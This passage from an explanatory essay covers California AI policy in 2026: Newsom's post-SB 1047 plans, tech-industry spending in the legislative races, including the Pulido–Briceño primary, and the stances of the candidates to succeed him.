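Newsom can say that the evidence he asked for in 2024 has arrived. Applying standards to all AI companies also answers his old complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models. But the politics had changed too. Curi (2026), in *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus*, called him a presumptive presidential candidate and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed both of the laws he was speeding up. The leading AI companies were also already working on ways to shut down their models. In September, at least, Newsom could get tougher on AI without the fight with the industry that he would have faced in 2024. The November plan goes further, and the companies' response to an actual bill will be a better test of how far he is willing to go against them.

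Politico also linked the November plan to a likely presidential run and described the plan as a roadmap for legislation, according to Political Wire's *Newsom Proposes AI Rules as 'Template' for Washington* (2026). The Political Wire article does not name the Politico reporter.

The plan needs approval from the legislature, and technology companies had just spent heavily to help elect its members. State law limits direct donations to a legislative candidate to $5,900 per election, but outside groups can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with the candidate. In *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, Johnson and Kimelman (2026) found from campaign finance records that technology interests supplied at least 20 percent of the contributions to such groups in the 2026 legislative races. Critics told them that the industry was trying to buy the legislature, and the industry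 replied that it was defending its interests like any other group.

Wolffe (2026) reports in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* that Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on the races. Much of it went to helping moderate Democrats beat more progressive, union-backed ones. Grow California, a group funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the investor Tim Draper, spent $24 million, and California Leads, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million. Almost all the candidates they favoured won, and at least nine Democrats with business backing are joining the legislature.

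One of them, Mark Pulido, ran for an Assembly seat covering parts of Orange and Los Angeles counties. His Democratic rival, the labour leader Ada Briceño, was ahead in her campaign's own polling in April. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting him before the June primary, most of it from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido finished ahead of Briceño, who blamed the money. She had a motive to blame it, but $9.2 million was a huge sum for an Assembly primary.

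This spending came two years after the SB 1047 veto, so it can't explain the veto. But it shows that the forces White and Korte described were still active, and that the companies were now trying to influence who wrote the laws as well as what was in them. Whoever paid for the advertisements, new members may still vote for tougher AI rules if voters are worried enough.

Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so he will not be governor for most of that debate. During the campaign to succeed him, the Democrat Xavier Becerra and the Republican Steve Hilton both said AI safety was important, but neither would commit to the guidelines in Newsom's September order, according to LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026).
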